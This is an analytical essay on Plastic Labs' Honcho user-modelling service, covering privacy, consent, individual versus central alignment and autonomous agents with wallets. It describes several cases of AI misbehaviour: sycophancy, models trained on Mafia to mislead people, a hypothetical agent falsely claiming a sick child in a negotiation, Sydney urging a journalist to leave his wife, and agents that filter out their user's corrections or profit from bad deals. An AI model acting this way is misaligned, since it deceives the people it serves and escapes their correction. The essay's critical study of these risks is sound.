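The self-hosted version of Honcho comes under an open-source licence, AGPL-3.0, and the hosted service's terms do not apply to it. Someone who runs Honcho on their own machine can read, erase and copy the whole database and decide who gets a key. If they also run the language model themselves, their messages need not go to an outside company. This gives full ownership to people who can manage a server. But the licence does more to make developers independent of Plastic Labs than to give users control over their data. If the maker of Erin's running coach hosts Honcho, the maker controls the database and the keys, and Erin gets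 whatever access the maker chooses to give her.

### Consent and the risks of a rich profile

When Plastic Labs advertised the hosted service, it told developers that Honcho learns about users "in the background", without surveys, and works out their psychology, values and beliefs. The company's terms require developers to tell users how their information is processed and to get any necessary consent. This answers the objection that nobody asked Erin only if each developer does it properly, and the product's appeal is that users don't have to do anything. A line about personalization in a sign-up form would hardly lead her to expect a record of her churchgoing.

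In the company's defence, language models in general have this ability. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which models accurately inferred people's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from their writing, even after anonymization. It adds that such inferences become more accurate as a conversation goes on. Any chatbot could be making them, and Honcho at least records them where someone can check them. But the same research makes the policy on de-identified data less reassuring, because text with the names removed can still reveal a lot about its author.

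Some of the people whose words Honcho processes never use the application. Honcho's documentation, for example, has guides for loading Gmail threads and meeting notes. Developers can turn off reasoning for particular peers, but these people have to rely on the developer to think of it.

Theft is also a risk. A thief who broke into the network would get a combined picture of Erin instead of the partial one each application holds. The theory of mind survey warns that models with theory of mind could help with fraud, and that developers could use the ability to encourage emotional attachment or exploit psychological vulnerabilities. A good Representation would make all of that easier. Plastic Labs replies that central storage removes the incentive for each application to build its own profile. That would probably reduce the number of detailed profiles, but it would not remove the chat logs,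 since the running coach has to receive Erin's messages to answer them.

Leer and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that modelling people's psychology is hazardous. They favoured secure computing as the remedy, and it later appeared in the company's roadmap. It would help against thieves and a curious operator, but less against an approved application that asks too much. At Honcho's lowest price, an application could ask a thousand questions about Erin for a dollar and store the answers as ordinary text. Her protection would depend on the rules for which questions Honcho answers, which is the same problem the half-marathon raised.

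The hosted service does not seem to have reached that stage. Its 2025 privacy policy lists eleven outside vendors, three of which can run the language models, and does not mention confidential computing. The terms open with a notice that the service has passed SOC 2 Type II, an audit of security controls, but a later clause states that it is not certified for SOC 2. One of these statements is presumably out of date, and a company that wants to hold people's identities should correct it.

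### Stanford's Human Context Protocol

The venture firm USV has also suggested that startups build a shared layer of user-owned data, and it names two other companies, Basic and Memory, that are working on the tools. If several such layers succeed but cannot exchange profiles, users will have to choose among smaller closed systems.

A common protocol could prevent this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab is developing one, the Human Context Protocol, with Consumer Reports' innovation lab. It connects assistants such as ChatGPT to whatever software manages the user's memory. A server between the two defines how preferences are structured, searches them when the assistant needs one, and updates them. A travel assistant could look up Erin's seating and meal preferences without receiving anything else.

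The protocol does not depend on how the memory software works, so no single company has to hold everyone's data, and people could in principle change provider without losing their preferences. Honcho could be one of the providers. The two designs differ more in what they share. Plastic Labs wants applications to draw on a model of the whole person, whereas the Stanford project shares preferences selectively, according to an application's role and purpose and the user's consent. Preferences do less damage if they leak, and people can easily check them. Erin knows whether she likes aisle seats, but she might struggle to say whether she has a growth mindset. However, a list of preferences may leave out the deeper inferences that Plastic Labs considers most useful.

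The Stanford project has a prototype and is working on a reference implementation, while Honcho is already a product that developers pay for. That difference matters because, as Barabander and Gorman pointed out, the first assistants to adopt the protocol would make it easier for their users to leave and would gain little until others joined.

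## Aligning AI to each person instead of to one central standard

Plastic Labs wants people to own their Representations partly so that they can decide how AI behaves towards them. In its 2025 launch announcement, the company said its mission was to "radically decentralize alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the values and goals that people intend it to have. Plastic Labs objects that developers train or prompt most applications to follow standards that users had no part in setting. It wants each person to set the standard for their own AI, which it calls individual alignment.

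Leer argued for aligning AI to each person in his March 2025 interview with Middle Tech. In a summary, the host called alignment "a UX problem" (UX means user experience) and described moving it from corporate systems down to the individual. On this view, the main fault of today's assistants is that companies build them for a general audience, so they don't fit any particular person. Researchers usually use "misalignment" more broadly, to include systems that deceive their users or help one person hurt another. A user could be delighted with an assistant that helped them hurt someone.

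### The principal-agent argument

Plastic Labs bases its reasoning on the principal-agent problem in economics. The problem arises when one person (the principal) has another (the agent) act for her, because the agent may want something different and each may know things the other doesn't. An estate agent who wants a quick sale, for example, may advise a seller to accept a low offer, and the seller can't easily tell whether the advice is good. Leer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Plastic Labs existed to eliminate this problem between people and AI. They expected AI agents to take over most services, so the agents' incentives and information would have to match those of each person individually.

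Together, the company's posts offer remedies for both halves of the problem. Honcho closes the information gap by showing the agent what the user is like and what she wants. Because the user controls the data, the agent's maker can't use it for other ends, which closes the incentive gap.

But economists worry mostly about what the client doesn't know about the agent. Someone selling a house, for example, can't see how hard the estate agent worked or what a buyer told him in private. Honcho doesn't close this gap, because it only gives the agent information about the user. Erin's running coach may know about her cholesterol and her church, but she can't tell whether it recommended a pair of shoes because they suit her or because the shop pays a commission. Agents often serve clients badly because they don't know what the clients want, and Honcho may well reduce that problem. But an agent that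 learns more about Erin without becoming easier for her to check also gains an advantage over her.

User control of the data does less to change developers' incentives than the company hopes. If Erin could take her Representation elsewhere, she could leave a bad coach without starting from scratch, and the threat of losing her might keep its developer honest. But this only works for faults she notices, and she wouldn't notice a hidden commission. Owning the profile also doesn't change who pays for the coach or who writes its instructions.

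In a 2023 paper, Leer and colleagues proposed a more radical answer, that a good enough model of a person might let an AI system act as that person, with "no meaningful practical or philosophical difference" between the two. If the agent is the person it acts for, their interests can't conflict. The paper cites the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can extend into the physical world.

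But a system can predict what someone wants without pursuing it. A good poker player predicts her opponents well and uses this to take their money. In practice, the developer has to instruct the system to use its predictions in Erin's favour. Knowledge of the user may be what an honest developer's system lacks, but it makes things worse if the developer is dishonest.

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* includes persuasiveness among the things that theory of mind can improve. In August 2025 Plastic Labs was exploring whether games such as Mafia, in which a few players secretly work against the rest, could teach models to understand people. It hoped the models would learn to detect deception, but also to build trust strategically and manage the flow of information to achieve their goals. The secret players win at Mafia by lying, so a model trained on such games might understand Erin better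 but would also have had a lot of practice at misleading people.

### When a good fit becomes flattery

A subtler risk is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. An assistant that knows a user's opinions has more to agree with. But knowing the user might also reduce flattery, as Plastic Labs seemed to suggest when it complained, in its post on peers, that today's assistants give everyone the same "generic, sycophantic outputs". For example, a coach that knows Erin is training for a half-marathon can tell her that she has skipped too many long runs.

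The team saw something like this in Bloom after the June 2023 update, when it reported that Bloom had become more like the person it was talking to: "Instead of simulating a tutor, it simulates you." The team considered this an improvement, compared it to having a favourite teacher, and said Bloom still pushed students to learn. However, a student who is sure Hamlet is merely lazy needs a tutor who reads the play differently.

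A demo from February 2024 made the risk more direct. A language model classified the user's current state, such as doing research or looking for company, and the software collected users' reactions to the bot's replies on Discord. Once it had enough, it searched for examples to add to the prompt that would improve later replies to that user in that state. The demo used these reactions to judge which replies were good, but people often approve of being agreed with. One person's vanity has little effect when a developer trains a single model on the reactions of thousands of people, but it can't be offset by other people's judgement when the software tunes itself to that person alone.

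The company could measure this by asking an agent questions on which the user's recorded opinion is wrong, with and without her Representation, and counting how often it corrects her. None of the tests on its blog up to March 2026 does this. An agent that flatters its user could do well on both the memory benchmarks, which test whether it knows what a user said, and the Discord test, which tested whether it could guess what a colleague would say next.

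### The complaint against central alignment

In the launch announcement, Plastic Labs asks readers to imagine a notebook whose manufacturer made it refuse to store memories, or a word processor that disapproved of its owner's style or ideas. It calls such restrictions "ridiculous", "paternalistic" and "limiting", and most people would agree. The complaint is strongest when someone is only thinking or writing. A novelist who needs a convincing murderer has good reason to be annoyed if an assistant refuses to help because other users might misuse the answer.

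The comparison to a notebook gets weaker as AI does more. The company says central alignment becomes less tolerable as people use AI for more "cognitive and agentic tasks". That is plausible for the cognitive tasks, but agents can also send emails and spend money, which a notebook can't. The professional services that the company expects personal agents to replace are a closer comparison. A lawyer works for her client but must follow rules he didn't set, such as the ban on forging evidence.

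Plastic Labs' *On Intellectual Respect* (2024) complains that developers had stopped giving language models "intellectual respect", by which it means trusting their abilities and accepting varied answers instead of forcing predictable ones. It calls Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, "cool" and Google's Gemini a year later "cringe". The company's view was partly practical, since the team thought Bloom improved when the model had more freedom to decide what mattered about a student.

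But Sydney also told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Freedom for the model is different from freedom for the user, and Honcho's design has to deal with both. The company says people should dictate how their AI is aligned, yet Honcho infers their values in the background and determines what is important. To dictate how her AI is aligned, Erin would need to be able to read and correct what Honcho infers about her.

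By early 2025 Plastic Labs had found a model that suited its views better, Hermes 3 from Nous Research. Nous trains its Hermes models to follow instructions neutrally. According to Plastic Labs, Nous argues that a language model has little agency, so safety measures belong in the systems people build around it. Plastic Labs rebuilt Bloom on Hermes 3, partly because the model expressed uncertainty when asked who it was, whereas most models said they were a company's assistant. The team then introduced the model to its role over several turns, explaining what Bloom was for before giving any formal instructions.

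In August 2025, Honcho used a more conventional model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, to answer applications' queries about their users. Anthropic trains Claude to its own standards, so in practice Honcho was adding personalization on top of a central standard.

### Which limits should remain

Moving safety out of the model leaves open who should provide it and what it should cover. In its blog posts up to March 2026, Plastic Labs does not say which limits should apply to everyone. The closest it comes is in the instructions for Bloom that it published in February 2025. It told Bloom to help users "in any way they request", but also to avoid promoting harmful activities. If a request could be harmful or harmless, Bloom should assume it was harmless and ask for clarification. If a user wanted to end the conversation, Bloom should always comply. These rules are reasonable for a tutor, but Plastic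 Labs wrote them, not the students, so its own application also had a central standard.

The clearest reason to have a central standard is to prevent harm to other people. The principal-agent problem concerns two parties, and solving it can make things worse for a third. A stalker's agent that shared his values and did exactly what he wanted would be individually aligned, and it could make him more dangerous than an unreliable agent would.

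Limits can also protect users from their own wishes, though a model of the person has more to offer here. Suppose Erin asks her meal planner for a burger on a Thursday, and her Representation records that she is trying to eat lighter during the week. The planner could order the burger, remind her of her plan or suggest a salad. Her preferences don't determine which it should do, because she wants both the burger and to eat lighter.

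Plastic Labs recognized this kind of difficulty in February 2024, when it described each human self as many changing identities. It wrote that people who are angry, sad or drunk can be "a completely different person", and it wanted software to detect such states and adapt to them. Adapting does little harm when the stakes are low, as in choosing lunch. If someone is suicidal, it could be the worst response, and a good friend would go by what that person wants on other days. An agent with a long record might detect that something is wrong more easily than a chatbot with no memory, but somebody has to decide beforehand that the agent should then stop going along with the user.

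Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, objects to starting from the individual. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues that people live in cooperative groups that coordinate on shared judgements of what is acceptable, and that these judgements shape what each person thinks and values. She would therefore have AI systems learn and follow a society's norms as they change, instead of having preferences or values built into them directly. She also considers static documents such as constitutions insufficient, so her argument counts against a fixed corporate rulebook too.

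Suppose Erin's agent and a colleague's agent negotiate over who will work a late shift. If each is loyal only to its user, Erin's agent might falsely claim that she has a sick child in order to win. The agents can't learn from a better model of either person whether bluffing is allowed, so they need a rule that both sides accept.

None of this addresses the company's point that users have no say in the standards they live with. But that is as much a reason to give people a say in common standards as to give each person their own standards.

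### Pluralistic alignment and the steerability test

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes pluralistic alignment, in which an AI system should be able to reflect diverse human values instead of a single set of preferences. This is compatible with individual alignment, but also with common limits, because a system could reflect many outlooks and still refuse to help users hurt someone.

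The roadmap proposed trade-off steerable benchmarks, which measure how well people can steer a model towards different perspectives. In December 2024 Plastic Labs published what it believed was the first one.

The team began with 100 personas from five personality schemes: Myers-Briggs types, the Enneagram, the Big Five traits, zodiac signs and tarot cards. GPT-4o wrote statements that each persona would agree or disagree with. A Leo, for example, should deny preferring a predictable schedule to a spontaneous one. A second model checked whether each statement fitted its persona, and the software removed near-duplicates. This left each persona with 30 statements to agree with and 30 to disagree with, or 6,000 in all.

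The team steered a model by giving it four of a persona's statements and telling it to play someone with those views. The model then predicted whether that person would agree with other statements, including ones written for the other personas. The model's accuracy on persona *q*'s statements while playing persona *p* is written *a(p,q)*. The score for *p* is the percentile rank of *a(p,p)* among all the values of *a(p,q)*. For example, a Leo's score measures whether a model playing the Leo does better on the Leo's statements than on everyone else's. The overall score is the average across personas.

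| Model | Steerability score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 89.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.2% |

These figures are ranks, so they don't directly measure how many answers were right. A model could misjudge a third of the Leo's statements and still get a top score for that persona if it did even worse on all the others. A model that ignored its instructions would average about 50%, so the useful part of the scale is the upper half.

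The results show that these models could pick up a role from four examples and stick to it. The results are much weaker evidence about real people. GPT-4o wrote the statements from well-known stereotypes, and the team chose the five schemes partly because they were so well covered in language models' training data. A model that recognizes an organized, punctual type from four statements can fill in the rest from the stereotype. Erin is less consistent, with salad on Thursday and ice cream on Saturday. No real person took part, so no one could point out that a model had got them wrong.

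The company did not claim that astrology is valid, and it raised some of these doubts itself. It asked how to tell true adaptation from "simple pattern matching" and how to make the test harder, since models given a few examples naturally do well on similar questions. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict opinions. The test does not measure whether the model would act on those opinions faithfully when doing so conflicted with its other instructions, and individual alignment depends on that.

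### Agents with identities and money of their own

In June 2024, Plastic Labs released YouSim, a game in which people type a name into an imitation command line and Claude simulates whoever they name, such as Socrates, a friend or an invented alien. The company meant it to advertise Honcho, reasoning that a model that can simulate anybody can also simulate the user.

In November 2024 an anonymous person launched a cryptocurrency token named after the game. Plastic Labs did not issue or control it, but supporters gave the company's grants programme about 7.6% of the supply. That month the company also described its mission more broadly, saying that AI should align to "any individual or community or organization" and that agents should be able to develop identities of their own.

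The donated tokens helped pay for the Xeno Grant, which Plastic Labs announced that December with Betaworks and the Solana Foundation, a backer of the Solana blockchain. Each successful applicant would receive $15,000 in cryptocurrency and a place on a four-week programme. The applicants had to be AI agents, although their developers could help. Each agent had to control its own inputs, hold and spend money through its own wallet, show some new autonomous ability, and contribute something useful as open source. Winners could join and vote in an organization of token holders.

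The company justified this by asking readers to imagine that another person determined all their inputs, that they had been brainwashed to follow orders, and that they could work only on someone else's tasks. "No one would call this freedom or autonomy," it wrote. Apart from the brainwashing, though, this is close to what a personal agent is for. A few months later the company wrote that "Your AI should be an extension of you." Its careers page promises both agents that act on a person's behalf and agents with "rich identities all their own". Both kinds can exist, but it is hard to see how one agent could fully be both.

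Control over inputs comes in degrees, so there are cases between the two. Erin could let an agent choose which websites to read and what to remember about a task while she kept the power to overrule it or shut it down, which is about as much freedom as an employee has. The agent would stop being an extension of her once it could also filter what she told it, because her corrections would have no effect if it filtered them out.

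Giving an agent its own money is harder to reconcile with serving a user. An agent that spends Erin's budget as she instructs gains nothing by cheating her. But if it owns its wallet and has to pay for its own computing, it can gain from a deal that is bad for her, which reopens the gap between the agent's incentives and hers that Plastic Labs set out to close.

Individual alignment doesn't cover an agent with no user, since there is no person to align it to. This may not be hypothetical, because the notes for Leer's Middle Tech interview mention a recent experiment in which a simulated identity received a grant and held its own wallet. If an agent like that did business with Erin's agent, her protection would have to come from rules that neither she nor the other agent had chosen alone.
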